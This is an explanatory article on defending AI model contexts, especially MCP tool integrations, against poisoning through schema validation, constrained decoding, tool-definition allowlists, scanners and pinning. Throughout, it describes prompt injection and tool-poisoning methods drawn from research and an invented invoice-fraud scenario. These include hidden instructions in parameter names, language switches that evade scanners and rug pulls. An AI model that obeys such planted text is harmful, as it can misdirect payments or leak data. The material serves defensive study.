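# Defending AI context against poisoning with schema validation, separation of content from instructions, and independent verification

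## What enters a model's context and how it can be poisoned

A large language model's context is all the text it receives before producing its next output, including the developer's instructions, the user's messages, the definitions of any tools it can call, the data those tools return, and documents fetched for the task. The model relies only on this text and what it learned in training, so anyone who can add text to the context has some influence over what the model does next. Context poisoning is the placing of instructions or false facts in the context to make the model act wrongly or reach wrong conclusions.

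The published defences fall into three groups. Schema validation uses ordinary code to check whether structured data has the fields, types and values that a schema allows. Separation checks where each piece of text came from so that only people entitled to instruct the model can do so, much as a prepared statement keeps user data from changing a database command. Verification checks a claim against a source other than the one that supplied it.

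### An invented example

In this invented example, a company uses an AI assistant to handle incoming invoices. An email arrives in a supplier's name with an invoice for 4,200 euros and a notice that the supplier has a new bank account. The assistant reads the email, looks up the supplier with a tool connected to the company's records, and drafts a payment. The employee who assigned the task wants the invoice paid to the right account, while the sender, who may not be the supplier, wants the money to go to the account in the email. If the notice is genuine, these are the same account, but the assistant can't confirm that from the email alone.

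### Many authors, one sequence of tokens

By the time the assistant drafts the payment, several people and systems have written parts of its context, most of them independently.

| Part of the context | Who writes it | In the invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | The application's developer | How to process an invoice |
| User message | The person using the application | The employee's request |
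| Tool definitions | Whoever runs the tool's server | What the supplier lookup does and what input it needs |
| Content read for the task | Potentially anyone | The email and the invoice |
| Tool results | The server, from whatever data it holds | The supplier's record |
| Earlier output | The model | Its reasoning and its previous tool calls |

Chat formats sort these parts into roles. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026) proposes a notation with four roles for the contexts of agents (models that work in steps and call tools). The system role holds instructions, constraints and tool descriptions, the user role holds external input, the assistant role holds the model's earlier output, and the tool role holds structured results. Tool descriptions therefore share the system role, which has the most authority, with the developer's instructions, even when a third party wrote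 them. The notation also allows tool results in the user role, where they would have the same label as the employee's request.

The application then joins everything into one sequence of tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model processes. A language model predicts each token from the tokens before it, so anything meant to affect the output must be in that sequence. A role is a stretch of text within the sequence, surrounded by special marker tokens, not a separate channel into the model. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents how these markers differ between model families. Each model learns the meaning of its own markers in training.

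In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how well a model learns these roles. They wrapped identical passages of web text in the markers of five roles (the four above, plus one for the model's private reasoning) and trained a simple classifier, or probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then ran it on a short conversation about gardening with gpt-oss-20b, a model with public weights. With the correct markers in place, the probe gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85 percent of being reasoning. With every marker removed, the figure was 83 percent. With the whole conversation wrapped in user markers, it was 85 percent again, and the probability of the same passages being user text was 2 percent.

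So the style of the text outweighed its label. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern in other models when they put user-style text inside tool markers, which is roughly what happens when an agent reads an email that sounds like an employee. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) rose with this confusion, from 2 percent where the probe measured the least to 70 percent where it measured the most. Labeling untrusted content correctly is useful, but it does not reliably prevent attacks.

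### How text arrives through the Model Context Protocol

Many applications now connect their models to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard from late 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's developer kits, four times the level at the start of the year.

Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) describes three kinds of participant in the protocol: hosts, clients and servers. The host is the application, here the invoice assistant. It assembles the context and keeps the full conversation. A server offers tools and data, and may be a program on the same machine or a remote service. The host creates one client for each server, and that client communicates only with that server. A server should receive only what it needs, and should not be able to see into other servers.

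That last rule limits what a server can read but does little to limit what it can write, because material from every server ends up in the same context. The supplier lookup shows where this happens. The message names below come from the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

1. The client sends the records server a `tools/list` request. The server returns its tool definitions, each with a name, a description in plain language and an input schema, written in JSON Schema, a standard language for stating which fields, types and values a JSON document may contain. The host places the definitions in the context. This is outside text, and it arrives before the model has done any work.
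2. The host adds the supplier's email. This is outside text too, from someone the company may never have dealt with.
3. The model selects the lookup tool and fills in the supplier's name. The client sends these to the server as a `tools/call` request. Text now flows outward, though the name in the request probably came from the email.
4. The server runs the lookup and returns a tool result, which the host adds to the context. The result can contain text, images, audio, links, whole documents or structured data, and all of it is outside material.
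5. The model drafts the payment from everything it has received.

A failed tool call also adds text written by the server. Under the specification, clients should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its request. The server can also change its tool list and notify clients, which then fetch the new definitions.

Older accounts of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), such as the security survey *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), describe an opening handshake and a lasting session between client and server. The July 2026 revision dropped both, and each request now carries its own protocol version and client identity, according to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). This makes servers simpler to run, but outside text still enters at the same points.

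### Three kinds of poisoning

**Instructions in content.** An attacker can hide a command in something the model reads for its task. The supplier's email might contain, along with the invoice, a sentence meant for the assistant rather than the accounts department. This is called indirect prompt injection because the attacker never types anything into the application and only needs to get a document, web page or message into the model's context.

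**Instructions in tool definitions.** Tool poisoning puts the command in the tool's name, description or schema. Microsoft's *Protecting against indirect prompt injection attacks in MCP* (2025) treats it as a special case of indirect prompt injection. The mechanism is the same, but the two differ considerably in practice. A poisoned email affects the handling of that email, whereas a poisoned description of the supplier lookup would be in the context for every invoice the company receives. People are also less likely to notice a poisoned description because, as Willison (2025) points out in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, the model receives the full text but applications do not normally display it to users. A server can also supply a harmless definition and change it after the user approves it. Willison adds that the underlying weakness exists wherever a model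 has tools and reads text from untrusted sources, not only in MCP.

**False facts with no instruction.** The email could give the wrong account number in the ordinary language of a supplier who has changed banks. It would contain no command and nothing addressed to an AI, and it could fool a human clerk too.

False facts are easy to overlook because so much of the work on poisoning concerns hidden commands. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) trained a small model to detect instruction-like content that conflicts with the user's request. The trained model caught only 0.7 percent of passages from PoisonedRAG, an attack that plants false statements among the documents a model retrieves. Before this training, the same model caught 14.3 percent, apparently because it flagged odd text more generally. One of the planted passages only misstated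 the number of episodes in a television season and contained no instruction to detect.

Falsehoods can also arrive in tool results. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) gave data-analysis agents accurate tables but altered what the tools returned. In one case the tool reported the correct top revenue figure but attached it to the wrong store. Over 118 tasks with a GPT model in three agent frameworks, the success rate was 92 to 99 percent with unaltered results and fell by 26 to 39 percentage points with altered ones. The altered data reached the agent in only 74 to 86 percent of runs, so these averages include runs that the alteration didn't affect. The tables were small and synthetic, most of them under a dozen rows, and the size of the drop may not carry over to a real accounts department. Still, the agents often gave wrong answers even though the correct data was available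 throughout.

Some agents keep a memory of notes that the application adds to later contexts, so a false fact can outlast the task that introduced it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) describes a document that presents a made-up login procedure as standard practice. The agent stores the procedure as company policy, and it then enters later contexts from the agent's own notes.

Terminology in this area is inconsistent. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) argue in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that "poisoning" means little until one names the thing poisoned, since the word also covers attacks on training data. MITRE, the non-profit behind a widely used catalogue of attacks on AI systems, uses "context poisoning" more narrowly than the definition above. Its *AI Agent Context Poisoning* entry covers an agent's memory and the earlier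 messages in a thread. Its *AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning* entry covers both false information and injected instructions in content that a tool will retrieve. Its *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* entry covers altered tool descriptions, hidden program logic and redirected outputs.

### From demonstration to the live web

Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text where a model will later retrieve it, dates from February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Prompt injection already had a name, but researchers had pictured the attacker as a user typing into a chatbot to get round its rules. Greshake and colleagues argued that applications built on language models blur the line between data and instructions, and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code. Their targets included Bing Chat, Microsoft's search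 chatbot, which could read the page open in a user's browser. Instructions on that page took effect even when the user could not see them. They also listed email as a way to attack assistants that process a mailbox.

Researchers carried out those attacks to show that they were possible. For three years, the evidence of anyone else doing it was mostly anecdotal. In April 2026, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) published a count in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion URLs for 3,963 known phrases, such as orders to ignore previous instructions. The URLs made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. After removing tutorials, news articles and other innocent matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages in a million.

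The people responsible were mostly not intruders. Some 81 percent of these injections were in content from the site's own operator, and under 2 percent were in comments and similar contributions from users. With further cases from two search engines for internet-connected machines, the total came to 15,387. The aims explain why site owners would bother:

| Aim of the injected text | Injections |
|---|---|
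| Disrupt the model's output, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Stop the reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Expose AI bots | 3,096 |
| Override the model's instructions for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

The rows add up to more than the total because some injections have more than one aim. Many of the injections look like attempts by website owners to keep crawlers away, and very few are attempts at theft.

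The injections also rarely work. Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing 100 of them, in four formats. The models followed the injected text in 3.9 percent of runs when they received the page as plain text, and in 1.1 percent when they received the HTML. Small models did worst, at 8 percent on plain text. The rate was probably lower for HTML because about 87 percent of the injections are invisible to a human visitor, and plain text lacks the markup that shows this. The HTML figure somewhat understates the models' vulnerability, though, because in a fifth of those runs the page was too long for the model to produce a usable summary. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and still followed it. The models could only write summaries, so the experiment did not test assistants that can draft payments, for which a success rate of one in a hundred would be more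 harmful.

In *AI threats in the wild* (2026), Google separately scanned Common Crawl and reported a similar mixture of pranks, attempts to win favourable mentions from AI assistants, attempts to keep agents away, and a few crude efforts at theft or destruction. It also reported that the malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but gave no absolute numbers.

Both scans give only a lower bound, and they miss some kinds of poisoning more than others. Common Crawl contains no private email and little from behind a login, which is the material an invoice assistant reads. A site can also show the archive's crawler a clean page and serve an injection only to AI agents. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99 percent of the injections they found try to override the model's task outright, but they searched largely for the wording of overrides, so they had little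 chance of finding subtler attempts and no chance of finding false facts. A page that gives the wrong bank account in a plain sentence matches no list of suspicious phrases.

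## Validating tool calls and tool results with JSON Schema

In schema validation, a developer defines what an acceptable message looks like, and ordinary code rejects anything that doesn't fit. The developer doesn't have to guess what an attacker will write, as they would when searching for suspicious phrases. The code gives the same result every time, however persuasive the text. But it checks only form, so the protection depends on how tightly the schema restricts what a message can contain.

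### A schema for the payment

In the invoice example, the assistant finishes by calling a tool that drafts the payment. The tool's input schema might look like this:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "supplier_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^SUP-[0-9]{6}$" },
    "account": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^[A-Z]{2}[0-9]{2}[A-Z0-9]{11,30}$" },
    "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 10000 },
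    "currency": { "type": "string", "enum": ["EUR", "GBP"] },
    "reference": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 140 }
  },
  "required": ["supplier_id", "account", "amount", "currency"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

Six keywords do most of the security work:

- `type` fixes the kind of value. The amount must be a number, so a sentence in that field fails.
- `required` lists the fields that every call must contain. Without it, a call with no account would pass, and the server would have to fall back on some default.
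- `enum` lists the only permitted values. An attacker who controls the currency field can choose between euros and pounds and nothing else.
- `pattern` is a regular expression that the text must match. The one for the account accepts the general shape of an international bank account number (IBAN). The `^` and `$` at its ends are essential, because a JSON Schema pattern can otherwise match any part of the text, and a valid account number followed by a paragraph of instructions would pass.
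- `maxLength` caps the number of characters. It is the only limit on the payment reference, which has to hold ordinary text.
- `additionalProperties`, when set to false, rejects every field that the schema doesn't list. JSON Schema allows unlisted fields by default, so without this line a call could carry an extra field that nobody reviewed but the server's code happens to read.

A schema can use the `format` keyword to declare that a field holds an email address, but validators for the current version of JSON Schema, 2020-12, don't enforce this unless a developer turns the check on.

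### One call through three checkpoints

The client inside the company's application, the server that runs the tool, and a gateway between them can each check a call against the schema. The gateway is a proxy that handles all of a company's tool traffic. Some frameworks skip validation, and the schema gives no protection where they do.

The client can check the model's arguments first, before anything leaves the application, because it already has the schema from the server's tool list. This check catches missing fields, wrong types and unlisted fields. Because the client works alongside the user interface, it can also show the employee the account number before sending the call. Model Context Protocol's page on tools recommends showing users a tool's inputs, partly to prevent data leaks, and asking them to confirm sensitive operations. However, the client normally gets the schema from the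 server, so its check offers little protection against a malicious server. If that server's schema includes a field for the user's private notes, a call containing those notes is valid.

A gateway applies one policy to every client and server behind it, including those whose developers forgot to validate. MuleSoft's *MCP Schema Validation Policy* describes a commercial gateway that checks whether each request follows the protocol and, if an administrator turns the option on, whether the arguments match the tool's schema. With that option on, the gateway also answers tool-list requests with the company's own trusted copy. When it can't validate a request, it returns an error. The policy supports only the June 2025 and earlier revisions of MCP.

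Since July 2026, MCP requests over HTTP have included the method and tool name in their headers, so newer gateways can route a request without reading its body. The release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026) presents this as a replacement for deep packet inspection. Routing by header doesn't validate the call, however, because most of the arguments are still in the body. The same revision removed sessions, and Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that gateways must therefore inspect every call, not just the start of a session.

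The specification requires the server to validate all inputs, whatever the client and gateway have done. The server also has information that the schema lacks, such as whether supplier SUP-004417 exists and whether this caller may pay it. Without sessions, a server that needs to keep state between calls returns an identifier, called a handle, which the model copies into later calls. A schema can check a handle's length but not whether it belongs to the caller, and Kale warns that injected text could supply a stolen one. Model Context Protocol advises servers that authenticate their callers to check on every call that the caller is authorized to use the handle.

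If the tool has an output schema, the server must return structured results that conform to it, and the client should validate them before the model receives them.

Calls and results are rejected differently. Under the specification, a call with a malformed request or an unknown tool produces a protocol error, which the client may withhold from the model. A bad argument, such as a date in the wrong format, produces an ordinary tool result with an error flag, which goes to the model for another try. If the assistant writes "euro" where the schema requires "EUR", one retry fixes it. But if injected text caused the bad argument, the same text can influence the retry, so it is worth limiting retries and logging rejections. The client rejects a result by keeping it out of the context, and can tell the model in its own words that the call failed.

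### What the specification requires, and what servers send

The Model Context Protocol's rules on schemas have changed in each of its last three revisions. The table draws on the protocol's *Key Changes* changelogs for June 2025, November 2025 and July 2026.

| Revision | Change |
|---|---|
| 18 June 2025 | Tools can return structured results |
| 25 November 2025 | JSON Schema 2020-12 becomes the default version, and servers report invalid arguments as errors the model can read |
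| 28 July 2026 | Schemas can use any 2020-12 keyword, structured results can be any JSON value, and new rules cover remote references and costly schemas |

Before July, a tool's input schema could contain only `type`, `properties` and `required` at its top level, according to *SEP-2106*, the proposal behind the July change (McBride and Hungerford, 2026). Read strictly, this definition excluded `additionalProperties`, although the November specification (Model Context Protocol, 2025) recommended setting it to false for tools that take no input. Structured results had to be objects, so a server returning a list had to wrap it in an object.

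The wider vocabulary brings two risks from schemas written by an attacker. A schema can use the `$ref` keyword to point to another schema at a web address. If a validator follows such links automatically, a malicious server can make the host fetch any address, including ones inside the company's network. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) forbids automatic fetching unless an operator has opted in, and says that validators should reject a schema they can't resolve instead of treating it as permissive. A schema can also nest alternatives so deeply that checking it takes too much processor time, so implementations should limit depth, size or time.

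A third risk comes from ordinary mistakes. McBride and Hungerford give the example of a lookup tool that accepts either an ID or a name, each defined in its own branch of the schema. Setting `additionalProperties` to false at the top of this schema would reject every useful call, because the keyword counts any field not listed beside it as additional, even if a branch defines that field. A developer might then delete the setting. JSON Schema 2020-12 has a separate keyword, `unevaluatedProperties`, for this situation.

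The proposal says that implementations must validate all inputs and outputs, but the specification says only that clients "should" validate results. In practice, servers often provide no schema to validate results against. *Structured Content vs Content*, a 2026 survey of open-source code, covers 22 popular MCP servers. Eighteen declared no output schema and returned only text. Eight of these sent JSON as text, which a client could parse, and ten sent prose, Markdown or similar. Three servers returned both structured data and a text version, and one declared output schemas in its code but removed them before they reached clients. In *Xcode 26.3 MCP server output missing `structredContent`*, a developer reports that the server in Apple's programming tool declares an output schema but returns no structured data. A strict client would have to reject every result from that server.

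A client could validate the structured data in a tool result and then give the model text that no schema has checked. Tool results have separate fields for text and structured data, and an output schema covers only the structured data. In the client half of *Structured Content vs Content*, ten of 19 implementations passed only the text to the model, four passed the structured data instead, and five passed both when both were present. A malicious server could put different data in the two fields, and a schema can't detect the mismatch. Some closed-source clients do better. In a user's tests from August 2026, reported in *MCP tool results containing only structuredContent are silently dropped*, Claude Code and the Claude and ChatGPT desktop applications preferred the structured data, whereas the code editor Cursor lost it when there was no text.

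### Constrained decoding

Validation checks output after the model has written it. Constrained decoding acts during the writing, by blocking every token that would break the required format. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, gives the usual formula. Let $p_t(v)$ be the probability that the model assigns to token $v$ at step $t$, and let $V_t$ be the set of tokens that the schema allows at that point. The decoder replaces $p_t$ with

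$$q_t(v) = \frac{p_t(v)\,\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]}{Z_t}, \qquad Z_t = \sum_{u \in V_t} p_t(u).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[v \in V_t]$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for any other, so every blocked token gets probability zero. Dividing by $Z_t$, the total probability of the allowed tokens, makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the assistant has reached the currency field, and the model gives "USD" a probability of 0.5, "EUR" 0.3, "GBP" 0.1 and everything else 0.1. The schema allows only euros and pounds, so $Z_t$ is 0.4, and the new probabilities are 0.75 for euros and 0.25 for pounds. Dollars are now impossible, but euros are still three times as likely as pounds. Similarly, constrained decoding guarantees that the account number matches the IBAN pattern, but if the supplier's real number and the attacker's both match, it doesn't change their relative probabilities.

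Constrained decoding can also prevent the model from asking for confirmation. The payment schema requires an account and has no value for "unconfirmed", so the decoder makes the model write some account number even if its most probable output was a question to the employee.

Constrained decoding covers what the model writes, including its tool calls, but not what a server sends back. The MCP specification notes that its structured results are unrelated to the "structured outputs" that model providers offer. The model's own output still needs validation as well. *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (Verma, 2026) points out that implementations differ in which schema features they support, and that JSON Schema cannot express some checks that compare one field with another.

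### How reliably models follow a schema

A strict schema does little good if legitimate output keeps failing it, because someone will eventually loosen the schema. Many applications put the schema in the prompt, validate the reply, and send any error back to the model for another attempt. Verma ran this loop on nine OpenAI and Anthropic models in August 2026. Each run took a question through three steps, with a separate schema for each step and up to three retries. The schemas used Pydantic, a Python validation library.

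Of 3,997 replies, 1,126 (28.2 percent) failed validation. Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of those failures. Its failure rate was 66.1 percent, compared with 3.5 percent for the best model, GPT-5.6-sol. With retries, 948 of 973 runs finished.

The most common failure, with 681 cases, looked trivial. The model had wrapped its JSON in Markdown code fences. When Verma removed the fences, only 48 percent of those replies passed. Most of the rest contained text over a length limit, but the original error message had reported only unreadable JSON, so the model had no information about the excess length.

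Length limits also caused failures without any wrapping. Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept writing 251 to 315 characters in a field capped at 250. When Verma checked the same 178 replies from that model against a schema with higher caps, the failure rate dropped from 15.7 to 5.6 percent. A short `maxLength` leaves less room for injected text, but a developer should measure how long legitimate replies need to be before choosing one. Verma also left Pydantic on its default setting, which ignores unlisted fields instead of rejecting them. A developer who wants the equivalent of `additionalProperties: false` has to change that setting.

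In one test, the providers' own schema modes, which use constrained decoding, made valid output less likely for large schemas. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on extracting data from 35 PDF documents, using five schemas with between 12 and 369 fields. The models produced valid output in 107 of 210 attempts (51 percent) with the schema in the prompt, but in only 77 (37 percent) with the providers' schema modes.

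The main reason was that each provider supports only part of JSON Schema. All three rejected the résumé schema, although putting it in the prompt had produced valid output in 62 percent of attempts. No model produced valid output for the 369-field schema with either method. Some results improved despite the overall fall. On research papers, for example, GPT-5.2 got 6 percent of fields right with the schema in the prompt and 51 percent with the schema mode. The totals also include failures unrelated to schemas, since the Claude models couldn't accept PDFs of more than 100 pages. The models, from the GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Claude 4.5 generations, are no longer the newest.

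Ferguson and colleagues concluded that schema modes work well for small, shallow schemas. The payment schema is one of these, with five fields and no nesting. They also found that on tables of sports results, 90 percent of outputs were valid, but only 12.5 percent of fields passed the accuracy check, partly because the check scored nested lists strictly.

### Reducing tool results to the fields a task needs

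An output schema describes everything a tool may return, which is usually more than the task needs. To pay an invoice, an agent needs the supplier's account number, but the lookup may also return an address, a contact history and free-form notes. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) proposed removing the unneeded data before the agent receives it.

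The method has two parts. In the first, ParseData, the application has a language model specify the expected data, its format, and its logical limits (such as an age between 0 and 120) before each tool call. When the result arrives, a model extracts only the data that meets this description, and the agent never receives the rest.

Some tasks need a long passage of text, such as an email to summarise, and the extracted passage could still contain an injection. The second part, CheckTool, gives the text to a model and checks whether the model tries to call a tool in response. If it does, the application either rejects the text or asks the model to remove the words that triggered the attempt.

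Yu and colleagues tested the method with three open-weight models on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 everyday tasks in banking, travel, messaging and office work. The attack columns below show results for the strongest of three standard attacks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Tasks completed without attack: no defence | ParseData | ParseData and CheckTool | Attack success: no defence | ParseData and CheckTool |
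|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 62 | 55 | 48 | 26 | 0.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70b | 49 | 38 | 29 | 22 | 0 |
| Qwen3-32b | 84 | 64 | 45 | 30 | 0.1 |

With both parts in place, the attacks almost disappear, but the agent becomes much less useful. Qwen3-32b, the best of the three models without a defence, completed barely half as many tasks. About half of that loss came with ParseData and the other half with the addition of CheckTool, where the model sometimes mistook ordinary data for a trigger and deleted it. ParseData alone kept average attack success below 2 percent for all three models, with a smaller loss of completed tasks. Giving ParseData the full conversation raised Qwen3-32b's completion rate from 64 to 72 percent but lowered Llama's from 38 to 26 percent. A simpler defence, in which a model chooses the necessary tools in advance, kept completion at 65, 44 and 72 percent, with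 attack success between 6 and 8 percent.

ParseData resembles schema validation, but a language model does the checking, and that model has to read the poisoned text. The three attacks used stock phrases and were not tailored to the defence, so the near-zero rates are probably optimistic. A related design has an isolated model return only typed values, which ordinary code can check.

Yu and colleagues also describe an attack that their method doesn't stop. A user asks the agent to send a payment to a doctor, and the text the agent retrieves gives the attacker's email address as the doctor's. The address has the right format and is the kind of information the task needs, and the agent calls only the tool it was supposed to. AgentDojo mainly tests for unauthorised tool calls, so the results in the table provide little evidence about this kind of attack.

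### What a valid message can still carry

The invoice email has the same problem. If the sender's account number is real, it matches the pattern and has correct check digits, so the payment would pass every checkpoint. The altered tool results in Tao and Yin's experiment, such as the right revenue figure beside the wrong store's name, would also pass a schema that requires only a name and a number. A server could compare the account with the one on file, but that goes beyond checking format to verifying against another source.

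Free text is the other large gap. The payment reference can hold any 140 characters, which is enough for a short instruction that will reach any person or model who later reads the payment record. The problem is worse for incoming material such as email. A schema for emails might require a sender, a subject and a body, but the body is a string of almost any length, so an email with an injection is as valid as one without. Validation protects best where a developer can replace text with a number, an identifier or a choice from a list, and it does very little for content that a model has to read as prose.

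A failed tool call can still pass hostile text to the model through the error message, which the server writes and an output schema for structured data doesn't cover. A malicious server could return an error on purpose and put instructions in it. A legitimate server can pass on hostile text by accident, because many validators quote the offending value. If the assistant copies a hostile sentence from the email into the currency field, such a validator rejects the value and repeats the sentence in the error. The server can avoid this by naming only the field and the broken rule in the message.

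The schema is also text that the model reads. Le tested how much its wording matters by having seven small models (1 to 14 billion parameters) solve arithmetic word problems from the GSM8K benchmark under constrained decoding. The output always had one field for the reasoning and one for the answer. In one condition the reasoning field had the neutral name "steps", and in another its name was an instruction to solve the problem step by step and show all the reasoning. The prompt and output structure were the same in both.

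| Model | Correct with neutral name (%) | Correct with instruction as name (%) | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1 | 79.4 | +4.3 (2.0 to 6.6) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.3 | 89.1 | +7.8 (5.8 to 9.8) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.4 | 69.8 | +6.4 (3.4 to 9.6) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.6 | 89.8 | +2.2 (0.6 to 3.8) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 15.4 | +6.0 (3.6 to 8.3) |
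| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.5 | 48.4 | −12.1 (−15.1 to −9.0) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5 | 76.4 | −3.2 (−5.4 to −1.0) |

The name of one field affected accuracy in all seven models, lowering it in two. The evidence was weaker on a harder set of mathematics problems, where only two models showed a clear effect, though one of them lost 17.8 points. Two other conditions put the instruction in the prompt's description of the schema, either alone or in addition to the field name. The effects weren't simply additive. Llama-3.2-3B, which did badly with the instruction in the field name alone, reached its best score, 68.5 percent, with the instruction in both places.

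The mechanism follows from how constrained decoding works. The decoder forces the model to write the field's name before its value, and the model then predicts the value from everything written so far, including that name. Blocking invalid tokens doesn't necessarily cancel the influence. Le shows that, for a score between 0 and 1, the blocking can shift the expected result by at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q \,\|\, P)},$$

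where $P$ and $Q$ are the model's distributions over the field's value without and with the blocking, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart they are. If an instruction in a field name improves the unblocked score by more than the sum of these limits for the two names, the improvement survives. The result concerns averages over random sampling, whereas the main experiments always took the most probable token, so it explains the pattern without predicting any single answer.

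Le tested a helpful instruction on small models, without an attacker. But in MCP the server chooses the field names, and the host puts them in the context with the rest of the tool definition. A schema from an untrusted server can therefore steer the model as well as restrict what it writes.

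## Checking tool definitions before the model reads them

A company can rely on the payment schema in the last section because it wrote the schema itself. A tool definition from someone else's server is entirely untrusted, including its titles and default values, so the client needs a way to decide whether to let it into the context.

An application has to decide whether to accept a tool definition before the model reads it. *Jumping the line*, by the security company Trail of Bits, points out that asking the user to approve each tool call comes too late, because the definitions are already in the context by then. A poisoned tool can therefore do harm without ever running. For example, the description of a currency converter could influence how the invoice assistant fills in the account number for a different tool. An application that plans its actions before opening any email is also exposed,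 since the planner needs the tool definitions.

### Where a definition can hide an instruction

Early work on tool poisoning focused on the tool's description. In *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025) tested other parts of the definition by modifying a server to put a malicious instruction in one place at a time and observing what the code editor Cursor did.

| Place of the instruction | Result |
|---|---|
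| A parameter's type | Cursor rejected the definition as invalid |
| The list of required parameters | The model tried to follow the instruction, but Cursor rejected the call because it contained an unknown parameter |
| An extra field that isn't part of the standard | The model followed the instruction |
| A parameter's name | The model followed the instruction, though the description was harmless |

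These were single demonstrations in one client, so they give no success rates. But they fit Le's finding that the wording of a field name changes a model's answers even without an attack.

A definition can also include annotations, which label properties such as whether a tool only reads data. An annotation is a claim by whoever runs the server. According to the Model Context Protocol blog (2026), the specification treats all annotations as hints, and clients must distrust them by default but can decide how much weight to give them.

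*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP clients in November 2025, including Claude Desktop, Cursor and Gemini CLI. Five had no static validation, meaning they didn't examine a tool's definition before passing it to the model.

### An allowlist of schema fields

The simplest check is to compare a definition's fields against a list of permitted ones. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, advises clients to keep such a list and reject any definition with a field that isn't on it. It also recommends allowing only plain text in descriptive fields, without markup, web addresses or anything resembling a command.

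An allowlist of schema keywords would have stopped Kosman's extra field. Developers have to add this check separately because an ordinary JSON Schema validator ignores keywords it doesn't recognise. The list now needs to be longer, since the July 2026 revision lets servers use the full JSON Schema vocabulary and a client whose list is too short will reject legitimate tools.

The check does not stop poisoned text in permitted fields. Every tool needs a description, and most need parameter names. Kosman's last test used only a name. A client could also approve specific names and structures for tools it already knows, as Kosman recommends, but someone would then have to review each new tool.

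### Scanning descriptions for instructions

A scanner searches the permitted text for signs of an attack. Shen and colleagues suggest that hosts strip commands and known injection phrases from descriptions, and that public registries of MCP servers also look for hidden characters. Commands are hard to filter because a good description often instructs the model too, for example by explaining when to use a different tool.

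In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) tested a scanner that checks tool descriptions with ordinary code and no language model. The first of its three checks looks for instruction patterns, such as a command followed by a tool name or web address. The second looks for encoded text, and the third flags any description longer than 500 characters. They ran the scanner on 45 attack scenarios and 125 benign descriptions from ten MCP servers.

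| Check | Attack scenarios rejected (of 45) | Benign descriptions flagged (of 125) |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction patterns | 20 | 6 |
| Encoded text | 0 | 1 |
| Length over 500 characters | 2 | 3 |
| Any of the three | 20 | 9 |

The instruction check caught every scenario that was detected, including both that the length check flagged. Six of the nine false alarms were descriptions that legitimately mention another tool from the same server.

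At a false-alarm rate of 7.2 percent (9 in 125), a company with 300 benign tools would get about 22 false flags (300 × 0.072 = 21.6). The sample is small, and a 95 percent interval for the rate runs from roughly 4 to 13 percent, or about 12 to 39 flags. Someone has to read each of them. If the collection also contains a poisoned tool, the scanner is more likely to miss it than flag it, judging by these scenarios.

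Some of the 25 scenarios that the scanner missed put their instructions outside the tool description, for instance in a tool result. Others phrase the instruction as a policy, use invisible characters, or switch to a language other than English. The language switch succeeded in 66 percent of runs in the researchers' main experiment, so the scanner misses at least one effective method. The scenarios came from published techniques, and an attacker who had read the scanner's rules would probably evade it more often.

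### Pinning an approved definition

Scanning a tool definition only at installation misses changes the server makes after approval. Security researchers call such a change a rug pull. Pinning detects it by storing the approved definition, or a hash of it, and comparing each later version with the stored one.

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes a tool that does this, mcp-context-protector. It runs as a proxy between the application and the server, and neither needs any changes. It follows a rule known as trust on first use:

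1. When the user adds a server, the proxy blocks all of its tools and withholds their descriptions from the application.
2. The user reads the server's instructions, tool descriptions and parameter descriptions in a separate command-line program.
3. If the user approves them, the proxy saves the configuration and lets the application use the tools.
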